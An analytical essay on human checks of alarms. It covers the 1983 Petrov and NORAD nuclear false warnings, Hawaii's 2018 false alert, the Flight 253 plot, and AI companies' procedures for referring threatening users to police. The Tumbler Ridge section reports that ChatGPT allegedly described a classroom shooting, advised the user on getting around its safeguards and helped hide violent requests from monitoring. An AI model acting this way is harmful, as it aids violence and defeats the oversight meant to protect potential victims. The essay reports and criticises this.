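That is good evidence that trained officers can recognise random false data when they have sensors to check it against. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and questioned whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray data. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning.

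### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The satellites had joined the warning system only that year. They reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors, at a time of year when the sun, the base and the satellite lined up.

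Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, because five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing. But the radars could give leaders only about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so they would have shown nothing for roughly the first half of a real attack either.

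Accounts differ on what he did next. Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action. One of them, the nuclear-weapons researcher Pavel Podvig, later wrote on the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that Petrov called the command centre above him and insisted that the alarm was false. That would have taken more courage than staying silent, because the computer sent its alarms up the chain of command automatically, and the satellites' designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

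Podvig praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it saved the world. At least three command centres stood between Petrov and anyone who could order a launch, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Even if everyone had believed the alarm, it could at most have led to a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. The 2000 article had called the incident "all but disastrous", but the later view rests on a fuller account of Soviet procedure. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov did not know either.

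Petrov's main reason was also less dependable than the outcome suggests. It depended on how few missiles the system reported, and a different fault could have produced a larger number. NORAD's screens had shown more than 200 in 1979. If the Soviet satellites had reported 200, the same reasoning would have led him to conclude that the attack was real.

Investigators later questioned Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for satellites that the military had rushed into service. The minister of defence had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both at once. Like the American radars, the new satellite provided a second source of evidence that was unlikely to fail in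 the same way.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

Hawaii's false missile warning in 2018 came from an officer's mistake during a drill, and no machine had reported an attack. The state cannot detect missiles itself and depends on federal authorities for a warning. On the morning of 13 January, its emergency agency ran the drill during a change of shift. The recording that started it repeated the word "exercise" at the beginning and end, but in between it included the words "this is not a drill". One officer thought the attack was real. At 8:07 he sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state, telling people that a missile was on its way and to take shelter.

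In 2018, a warning officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a false missile alert. McGinnis, an official at the Federal Communications Commission, told Congress in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that the officer was the only person on duty who believed the attack was real, so a rule requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. The Hawaii agency had no such rule. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift would run the drill and was not in the room. The phone networks passed on the message within seconds, as designed, and the carriers had no discretion to question it.

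The agency realised the mistake quickly but took far longer to correct it. US Pacific Command gave this timeline to the Senate Commerce Committee:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:10 | The head of the state's military contacts Pacific Command to confirm that there was no launch |
| 8:12–8:13 | The agency stops the alert from spreading further |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Twitter that there is no threat |
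| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones and broadcasters |

The Hawaii agency knew by 8:13 at the latest that its missile alert was false, but most of the public was not told for another half hour. Its checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. Staff sought approval from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which they did not need. Senator Brian Schatz, who could not get through to Pacific Command himself, said jammed phone lines had made the delay much longer. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, the officer who had sent the alert did not respond when told to cancel it, and a colleague had to take over his computer.

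State investigators found that the officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert had mistaken drills for real events at least twice before, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert* (2018). The agency dismissed him, and its head resigned. The officer's record reflects on his managers as well as on him, because they had known of the problem and still let him send a statewide alert on his own.

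The agency now requires two people to approve an alert, according to *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018). That could delay a real warning if the second person is away from the desk, but a delay of a few seconds seems reasonable if it prevents a statewide panic. Pacific Command also added the agency to its classified conference call, so state staff hear about a launch from two sources at nearly the same time.

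### A father's warning

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 on its way to Detroit. His device ignited but did not explode. Feinstein and Bond, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said this was the only reason the attack failed.

His father had gone to the US embassy in Nigeria in November to warn officials about him. The embassy sent the information to the National Counterterrorism Center, which collects reports on suspected terrorists. KPBS (2010) reported that when the State Department searched its records, it did not find his US visa, largely because of a misspelled name. The system wrongly returned no result, and staff took this to mean that he had no visa. This resembles the errors of omission in experiments on automation bias.

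The officials had weeks rather than the minutes available to the missile-warning officers, but they also had far more to read. The centre had only dozens of staff to process thousands of names a day. If 50 people had shared 5,000 names, each would have had less than five minutes per name in an eight-hour day. Under that pressure, a reviewer is likely to judge each report by itself without investigating further.

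The White House (2010) review of the attempted attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 blamed human errors and "a series of systematic breakdowns". It found that the government had enough information to uncover and potentially disrupt the plot, but analysts had failed to connect it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) listed 14 points of failure. As quoted in The Weekly Standard's *The System Failed* (2010), the committee blamed technical problems, misjudgements by analysts and competing priorities as well as human error.

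The administration said that agencies had shared the intelligence but failed to understand it, while Senators Feinstein and Bond said that some CIA material and intercepted communications had never reached the right places. If the administration was right, the centre needed more or better analysts, but they would have helped less if the senators were right and some of the evidence was still missing.

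Hindsight makes the failure look simpler than it was. Investigators started with Abdulmutallab's name and searched backwards, while the analysts had thousands of names and no way of knowing which mattered. Even so, a father's report about his own son is much stronger evidence than an unusual booking. The least drastic response would have been to question the son and search him carefully before he boarded. The cost rule would have justified that even if the father was very probably mistaken.

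President Barack Obama's *Presidential Memorandum Regarding 12/25/2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack* ordered changes to intelligence, screening and watchlists. The counterterrorism centre also set up teams to pursue fragmentary leads, a job that nobody had clearly been responsible for before.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israel had guarded the border with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Surveillance soldiers, most of them young women doing their military service, watched the video.

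In the months before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, several Israeli soldiers who monitored the Gaza border reported that Hamas fighters were training to break through the fence and behaving unusually near it. Their superiors discounted the reports. Military intelligence had also obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, but officers thought the group couldn't carry it out.

More signs appeared the night before the attack, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Senior officers conferred by phone in the early hours. They thought an exercise or a defensive measure was more likely than an attack, and did not send large reinforcements. Some of the same signs had appeared before without an attack, and officers feared that a visible response would reveal how they got their intelligence.

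The assault began at about half past six. Attackers used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications towers and remote-controlled guns, and thousands of people crossed the border. Too few soldiers were in place to back up the machines. Many of the surveillance soldiers at the Nahal Oz base were killed or taken hostage.

The Israeli military's own inquiries into the October 7, 2023 attack, published in February 2025, concluded that commanders had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war, and had interpreted new evidence to fit that belief. They also found that the military had relied too heavily on the fence and on getting an early warning. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, resigned. In November 2025 a panel of retired senior officers judged some of the inquiries inadequate, and Halevi's successor disciplined several commanders, dismissing some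 from reserve duty.

The military was investigating itself in these inquiries, so the outside panel's criticism deserves some weight. But on the central point, the inquiries went against the military's own interest by attributing the failure mostly to senior officers' assumptions, and much less to a lack of information or to the soldiers watching the screens.

### Did people save the day or cause the trouble?

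The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are the best evidence that people protect us from computers' mistakes. Each time, computers reported an attack and officers correctly rejected the report. The American officers could do so because the system's designers had given them a direct view of the sensors, so it is hard to divide the credit between the officers and the engineers. Brown praised the design for letting human judgement override computer mistakes.

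People also helped cause some of the alarms. Somebody may have put the test scenario into the live system in 1979, and NORAD's search for the faulty chip sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that defence officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that they had organised the system badly. The design of the line-check message supports his argument, because an engineer had chosen to test the lines with a blank attack warning, which any one of many small faults could have filled in.

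Abdulmutallab's father and the Israeli surveillance soldiers each recognised a danger but had no authority to act on it. Some people were therefore right in both missed attacks, even though those attacks, like the Hawaii false alarm, seem to support the view that people are the weak link. Replacing the soldiers with software that recognised the same training exercises would not have helped if its reports had gone to the same commanders with the same beliefs about Hamas.

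The outcomes are better explained by whether people could check their first impression against separate evidence, and whether the result reached someone who could act. In 1980 a phone call to NORAD and a look at the sensor display were enough to show that the warning was false. In Hawaii the officer's colleagues knew it was a drill, but he was not required to ask them. In 2009 the father's report and the visa record were in different databases, and a spelling mistake kept officials from linking them.

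People's actions while they were still unsure also mattered. SAC started its bombers' engines on data it already had reason to doubt, because bombers on the ground could not have escaped a real attack. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent, since many steps remained between starting an engine and dropping a bomb. In 2023 the Israeli commanders had hours to act, and waking more troops near the border would have been a similar precaution.

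Such precautions have drawbacks, as the officers' fear for their intelligence source shows, and in the nuclear case they could be dangerous. After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule this out, and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

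### What a few famous cases cannot prove

These cases became famous because they were frightening or ended badly. Most alarms leave no such record. Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences that American officers held about signals from the warning system over 18 months:

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
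| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Officers evaluated a possible threat to North America 147 times, about once every four days, and almost nobody remembers these occasions. Only two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned the computer faults. One of the others came after a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile, and the other came after the Soviet Union launched a real missile for training.

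The full record is more reassuring than the famous cases, since there was no attack and officers never went on to the final conference. But it does not establish how reliable they were. Suppose that an officer has a probability *q* of accepting a false alarm as real, and that each alarm is independent of the others. The probability of getting *n* false alarms right in a row is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

Even an officer who was wrong 95% of the time would have a 5% chance of judging a single alarm correctly, so we can learn almost nothing about the success rate from one good decision, such as Petrov's. With an error rate of about 2%, there would be the same 5% chance of making 147 correct decisions in a row. At 98 possible threats a year, that rate would mean about two wrong judgements annually. Later checks might catch those mistakes, but the rate would be alarming for nuclear weapons, and the record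 can't rule it out.

This calculation also treats the alarms as equally hard to judge, though most were probably much easier than a realistic test scenario on every screen. Like the BioWatch officials' record, the officers' record does not show whether they would recognise a real attack.

Historians can only study nuclear false alarms that ended well. If an officer had wrongly confirmed an alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few people would be left to study the case. The surviving stories therefore tend to make human judgement look good, whether it was skilful or lucky.

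For terrorist attacks the bias is in the opposite direction. A missed attack leads to a public inquiry, while an analyst who correctly connects two reports may prevent an attack that nobody hears about. Most warnings are false, so ignoring one usually does no harm and attracts no inquiry. Inquiries therefore contain many examples of poor judgement and few of the ordinary decisions needed for comparison.

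Near misses are valuable partly because they lead to an inquiry without anyone having died. ODNI's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence*, a review of Flight 253 and a shooting at Fort Hood, opens with a remark by Thomas Kean, who had led the commission on the 2001 attacks: "In a way, I think this Christmas Day bomber did us a favor." Agencies can also learn from less visible failures if someone records them. Before June 1980, NORAD did not count false messages caused by computer faults, although its staff thought they happened two or three times a year. The FCC had no system for reporting false public alerts when Hawaii sent its warning.

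### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, mostly because they worry about AI in warning and command systems. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision itself. A US law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

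Russia joined neither of the joint statements. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia voted against it. As of 2026, governments have committed to human control only through national policies and political statements. No treaty requires it, and no country has agreed to let others inspect its command systems to check.

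The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 commitment also covers the information on which leaders base that decision. The false alarms show why this difference matters. A president who had ordered retaliation because of NORAD's false display would still have complied with the Biden-Xi statement, since a person would have made the decision.

Even a very automated system can leave the last step to people. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that sent firing orders to the missiles. Those officers would have had little information and nobody to consult.

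The time allowed for a decision may matter more than either wording. Podvig thinks Petrov's alarm would not have led to war, mainly because Soviet commanders planned to wait for actual explosions. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that the United States weakened a similar safeguard in the late 1970s, when it included in its war plans the option of launching while an attack was still under way. Leaders who wait for explosions will eventually learn that an alarm was false because none occur, but if they plan to launch before the missiles land, somebody has to recognise the error within minutes.

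## When do AI companies report a user to the police?

Reviewers at an AI company usually have more time than a missile-warning officer, but much less information for checking an alarm. The officer can call another command post or look at a second sensor, while the reviewer has to judge only from what someone typed to a chatbot whether that person is planning a shooting, writing a thriller or venting after a bad day.

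If an AI company doesn't report a threat that a user makes to its chatbot, probably nobody else will notice it. Friends and strangers can see and report a threat on social media, but normally only the company can see what a user writes to a chatbot (Mother Jones, 2026).

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, checks alarms in stages, according to its post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). Software first examines what users write and how they behave. This software includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), AI models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and tools that compare files with the digital fingerprints of known harmful files.

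When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages and looks for any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass it up for closer study. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account at once, close the user's other accounts and stop the person from opening new ones.

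A small share of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, get a deeper investigation. Investigators rate the risk using "structured criteria", which OpenAI's post does not include, and consult mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that the triggers for a referral can also vary with each country's regulations.

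Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI will review the case again. An appeal is of little use against a referral to the police, because officers may already have visited the user.

These stages resemble the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but a DNA company that doubts an order can get new information by asking the customer's institution, whereas OpenAI's investigators mostly read more of the same person's chats. An expert may understand those chats better than the software did, but still can't find out from them whether there is a gun in the house.

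The number of messages also limits how carefully reviewers can read them. By the spring of 2026, ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and handled over 2.5 billion queries a day. If the software flagged one query in a million, reviewers would have 2,500 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, OpenAI would need 52 people reading for eight hours every day. OpenAI has not published the real rate, but in August 2025 it described its reviewers as "a small team".

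### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user who had written at length about scenarios involving gun violence. Several employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for doing so, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them, according to Mother Jones.

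On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. The victims were her mother and stepbrother, five pupils at the local secondary school and an educational assistant, as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police two days later. Once the attacker's name was public, the company also discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting banned users who came back had missed her.

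#### Old and new criteria

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's August 2025 policy used a similar test, under which the company might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

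The newer test requires less evidence, though it sounds almost the same. Staff now look for a risk of violence rather than the planning O'Leary had described, and the user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary said that under these rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today.

That is probably true, but OpenAI's staff now know what the user went on to do. A better test would be to mix the June file with a few hundred similar ones, have reviewers who did not recognise it apply the new criteria, and count how many they referred. If they referred that file and five others, the criteria would look very good. If they referred all of them, the criteria would have led OpenAI to report this attacker only by reporting every similar user.

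The new rule also still uses the word "imminent". In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so OpenAI's leaders were literally right that it was not imminent. Reviewers who read the new rule just as literally would have the same reason not to refer a similar case to the police. If they would now refer it, they must be reading "imminent" more loosely, and OpenAI would help them and the public by writing down how loosely to read it.

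OpenAI may have had another chance to catch the case. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which must have been before the attack, but she did not say when the looser rules took effect. If they took effect before February, OpenAI could have used them to review the accounts it had banned under the stricter rules. Any agency that lowers its threshold should probably review its old cases this way, since it already has the files and can easily find the most worrying ones.

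#### Would a report have prevented the attack?

Nobody knows whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. The police had already dealt with the attacker. They went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. At one point they also took guns from the house and later returned them, but she used different guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily and had posted violent material online.

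This history supports both sides. The police had plenty of warning without OpenAI and did not prevent the attack, so one more report might have changed nothing. But the police had never seen the chats, and OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew nothing about the fire or the guns. Each had evidence that would have made the other's more alarming. Similarly, officials might have stopped the Detroit bomber if they had connected his father's warning with his visa record, which was in a separate database.

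Although OpenAI can reverse a ban, this one may have made matters slightly worse, because the company lost track of a user who had alarmed its staff. She carried on with another account that nobody was watching. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around bans this way, and a source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI had been trying to limit its corporate risk. Both spoke anonymously, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI has acknowledged the ban and the second account.

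Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the town in an April letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. Within days, victims' families filed seven lawsuits over the chatbot's design and the failure to report, according to Michigan Public (2026).

#### The chats

Almost nobody in the public debate had read the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT before September 2026, when Mother Jones published an account of what it said were those conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the article said that the chatbot had vividly described the use of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised the user on getting around its safeguards. Follman, the reporter who broke the story, quotes some of that advice, "Just be clever about it," in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler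 Ridge Shooter* (2026).

The article did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *‘Horrifying’*). The Canadian government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and Follman was still trying to get answers from the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the digital safety bill his government had already proposed (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

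In December, new court filings quoted the chats without redactions for the first time, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). NPR also reported that OpenAI had failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s violent fantasies* (2026) reports that the families' amended lawsuit describes chats ranging from elaborate mass-shooting scenarios to help with making a gun part. The families' lawyers chose which passages to use, so the filings may not give a balanced picture of the whole record, but direct quotations in a court document are still much stronger evidence than an article with undisclosed sources.

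Judging the reviewers fairly requires knowing which of these messages they had in June 2025. Messages on the second account would show a failure to catch a returning user, but they would not be evidence of how well the reviewers read the first account.

The chats also show that a chatbot can help a user make a violent request look harmless. The software that is supposed to flag the request may then miss it, and reviewers may never get an alarm. Other monitoring systems don't have this problem. An air filter, for example, doesn't help an attacker hide a microbe. Reviewers would have a better chance of noticing such requests if the software examined the chatbot's replies as closely as the user's messages.

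### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day and one for every four million users. When it announced the figure on 30 October, it said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters, which countries' police received them, how many concerned a threat to one person and how many a larger plot, or how many led to an arrest. Without the earlier figures, it is impossible to tell how much the looser criteria increased referrals.

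OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators accused the farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without the chatbot's replies.

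If the farmer did mean to kill his son, the referral may have saved the boy's life. But it is odd evidence for the figure of 200, because OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began (54 days before 13 August is 20 June). Neither story involves a mass-casualty attack in the usual sense, although an attack on several police officers might have become one.

The lawyer's complaint matters whether or not the farmer is guilty. A message can mean something different if the chatbot has just suggested a violent story or urged the user to see a doctor, and police who receive only the user's messages have to guess what the chatbot said.

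#### Why the figure can't show how well the system works

To calculate the referrals' precision and count the misses, one needs to know how many of the 200 people were planning violence and how many others were planning it but went unreported. Both of the invented companies below could truthfully announce 200 referrals.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from the software | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
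| Referrals to the police | 200 | 200 |
| Attackers among those referred | 100 | 2 |
| Attackers not referred | 5 | 100 |
| Precision of referrals | 50% | 1% |
| Share of attackers missed | 5% | 98% |

Company A has an extremely good system. Company B sends the police to 198 harmless people and misses nearly every attacker. The number of alarms also matters, because it shows how many alarms reviewers have to discard, and so whether misses are likely to occur in the review or in the software. If Company B's reviewers discard 999,800 alarms, many of the missed attackers may be among them, and better reviewing could help, but it could not help find attackers the software never flagged.

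OpenAI does publish detailed counts of other things, so counting is clearly not the difficulty. Its *Trust & transparency* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. In the same six months it sent 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation, or about 700 a day, to the American clearing house for such material.

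Outcomes are harder to measure, because the police would have to tell the company what they found. They may refuse for reasons of confidentiality, as with the European passenger units. Even when they do share this, an arrest is a poor measure of success, because writing a threat is a crime in many places and the police can properly arrest someone who never meant to carry it out.

Misses are harder still, but some come to light after an attack, when the police or the company can check whether the attacker had an account and whether anyone had flagged it. Mother Jones describes four attackers who had used ChatGPT: the one in Tumbler Ridge, a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, a veteran who blew up a truck in Las Vegas, and a boy who stabbed three girls at a Finnish school. OpenAI is known to have flagged only the Tumbler Ridge user beforehand. It identified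 the Florida suspect's account after learning of the shooting.

In the Florida chats, the suspect asked about operating his gun three minutes before the shooting began, too late for a person to read the question and call the police. But he had earlier asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. A reviewer who read those questions together might have had time to act.

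OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are meant to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to publish any particular figure. The most useful additions would be the number of alarms, cases that reviewers escalated and referrals to the police; what the police found in a sample of those referrals; and how many known attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred. This information would not identify any user or explain how to evade the software.

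### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users. Two cases drew most of the attention in the autumn of 2026.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning and banned his account. The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. As of 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts the case from the Standard's reporting and adds that, days after the messages, guards stopped a separate threat in Anthropic's lobby, where a man said an executive would be killed.

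The other user was a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early on 26 September she wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home on a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a "diary" (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

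Either explanation could be true, but a person with real plans might also give either one after being caught. Anyone who can't see the joker's face will read a joke about shooting a named man as a threat. People also write in diaries about things they would never do. Even a conviction in Florida would not show whether the plans were real, because the charge concerns the written threat.

Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of those threats came through Claude or the company's support chat, according to police records described in Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Including the Florida case, there were at least six reports about chats. The table shows the four reports with the most detail.

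| Month | Threat | View of Anthropic's staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A customer in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, said he would bring his pistol to the office | Credible, after a background check found past violence | The man says he still uses Claude and that the company was right to report him |
| July | A user said he or she would bomb the headquarters that afternoon | Not credible | Unclear whether the police arrested anyone |
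| August | A user said he had a rifle and had the chief executive in his sights | The employee who spoke to police was not worried for himself | A ban, but no arrest by 4 September |
| September | A user threatened a Florida sheriff's office | Serious enough to report | An arrest on a felony charge |

Anthropic seems to use a lower threshold than OpenAI for reporting threats to the police, at least when Anthropic is the target. Its staff reported some threats they did not believe, partly to have them on record. This is reasonable, because a potential victim may go to the police without first proving that a threat is genuine. But the same staff also decide how to treat threats against strangers, and they risk taking a weak threat to a colleague more seriously than a stronger one to a school they don't know. Too few cases have been published to show whether they do.

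The reports were also slow. The company told the police about the July bomb threat a day after the afternoon when the bombing was supposed to happen, and about the August threat after almost four days. The delay makes sense if the staff thought the users were harmless, but if the messages were waiting in a queue over the weekend, a real attacker could have acted long before anyone called the police. A spokesperson said the process was "working as intended" in the August case, but this would be more reassuring if there were a target for how fast the process should work.

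The decisions about accounts are also hard to explain. Anthropic's employee believed the Oklahoma man's threat, but the man says he kept his account, while the man who said he was joking lost his. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but an outsider can't tell.

At least one report reached police in another country. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), Anthropic gave the FBI a South Korean user's details and messages after he threatened the company's headquarters, and the Korean police who visited him found nothing dangerous. As in the Brazilian case, the officers who had to decide how to approach him received the evidence third-hand.

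### What the companies disclose

Brinsa accepts that Anthropic may have been right to call the police in San Francisco and Florida, but objects that nobody outside the company can see how it decided. Anthropic's policies describe what it may do, such as giving information to the authorities in an emergency that could cause death or injury. Brinsa could not find out who makes the decision, how quickly they make it, what threshold they use, or what happens to conversations that fall just short of it.

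In *AI Accomplices?*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for the same chain of decisions in what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about their handling of violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper on 23 November 2026. Brinsa cites their work to support the argument that a company's published policy can differ greatly from what its staff and software do.

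A study of published policies can show what a user could have known before typing. It can't show how well the reviewers work, because a company could have a careful procedure and a vague policy, or the reverse. For example, OpenAI told users fairly clearly in its August 2025 policy that reviewers might read their chats and call the police, but nobody could have learned from the policy that a file like the one from Tumbler Ridge would fall below the threshold.

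Including Meta is also useful because it has released models that anyone can download. When people run these models on their own computers, Meta does not see their conversations, so it has no alarms to review and no users to report.

### Should companies report sooner?

Several specialists in threat assessment think that AI companies wait too long to report users to the police. These specialists judge whether a troubled person is moving towards violence, usually in teams that include police officers and mental-health staff. In past mass shootings, relatives, teachers and colleagues often each knew something worrying, but nobody combined the information. One American practitioner told Mother Jones that companies discuss a case, worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it".

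On this view, companies should not use the "imminent and credible" test, because it requires reviewers to finish assessing a threat before they hand over the evidence, though they know the least about the user's life. Reviewers should pass on serious concerns and let a team with access to police and health records decide whether they are credible.

Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil-liberties advocate, is more doubtful. He told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that the police have often responded badly to the reports they received. A needless police visit can do severe harm. At Kenwood High School, officers handcuffed a student over a snack packet, and a person in a mental-health crisis may react much less calmly than he did. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI similarly explained its caution by saying that unnecessary police involvement could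 distress users and their families.

Reporting may also silence people who need help. Someone who expects a visit from the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. The chatbot then can't suggest a crisis line, and no reviewer will see if the thoughts turn into a plan. We can only guess how many users would react this way, but OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for suicidal users. Its 2025 policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Many mass shooters are suicidal, so reviewers may have to decide which policy applies to a user who talks about both suicide and violence.

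Another objection is that private employees are doing police work. To read someone's chats, the police normally need a legal order, which a court or another authority can refuse. A company that volunteers the information skips this step. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received about 73 government requests for content per quarter, and in the third quarter it made more than 200 referrals. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one request can cover several accounts and a referral need not include whole conversations. Still, the company's staff now seem to start a large share of the cases in which police learn what somebody told ChatGPT.

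Much of this disagreement comes from treating every report as a call for armed officers. Under the cost rule, a gentler response justifies a lower threshold for reporting, so a company could send weak concerns to a threat-assessment team for information and keep urgent calls for cases like the one in Florida. In Tumbler Ridge, such a report would have reached people who already knew the address. They might have sent a nurse and an officer to talk to the family, which would have done little harm if the chats were fiction.

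Such a channel would need limits, because companies have an incentive to overuse it. After Tumbler Ridge, a company that fails to report an attacker faces lawsuits and public anger, while a needless report burdens the user and the police rather than the company. The legally safest policy would be to report nearly everything. The teams would then get thousands of weak reports and might learn to ignore them, as pilots in simulators ignored a warning display that was usually wrong. If the teams told companies which reports had been useful, and published the share that were, this problem would be easier to notice.

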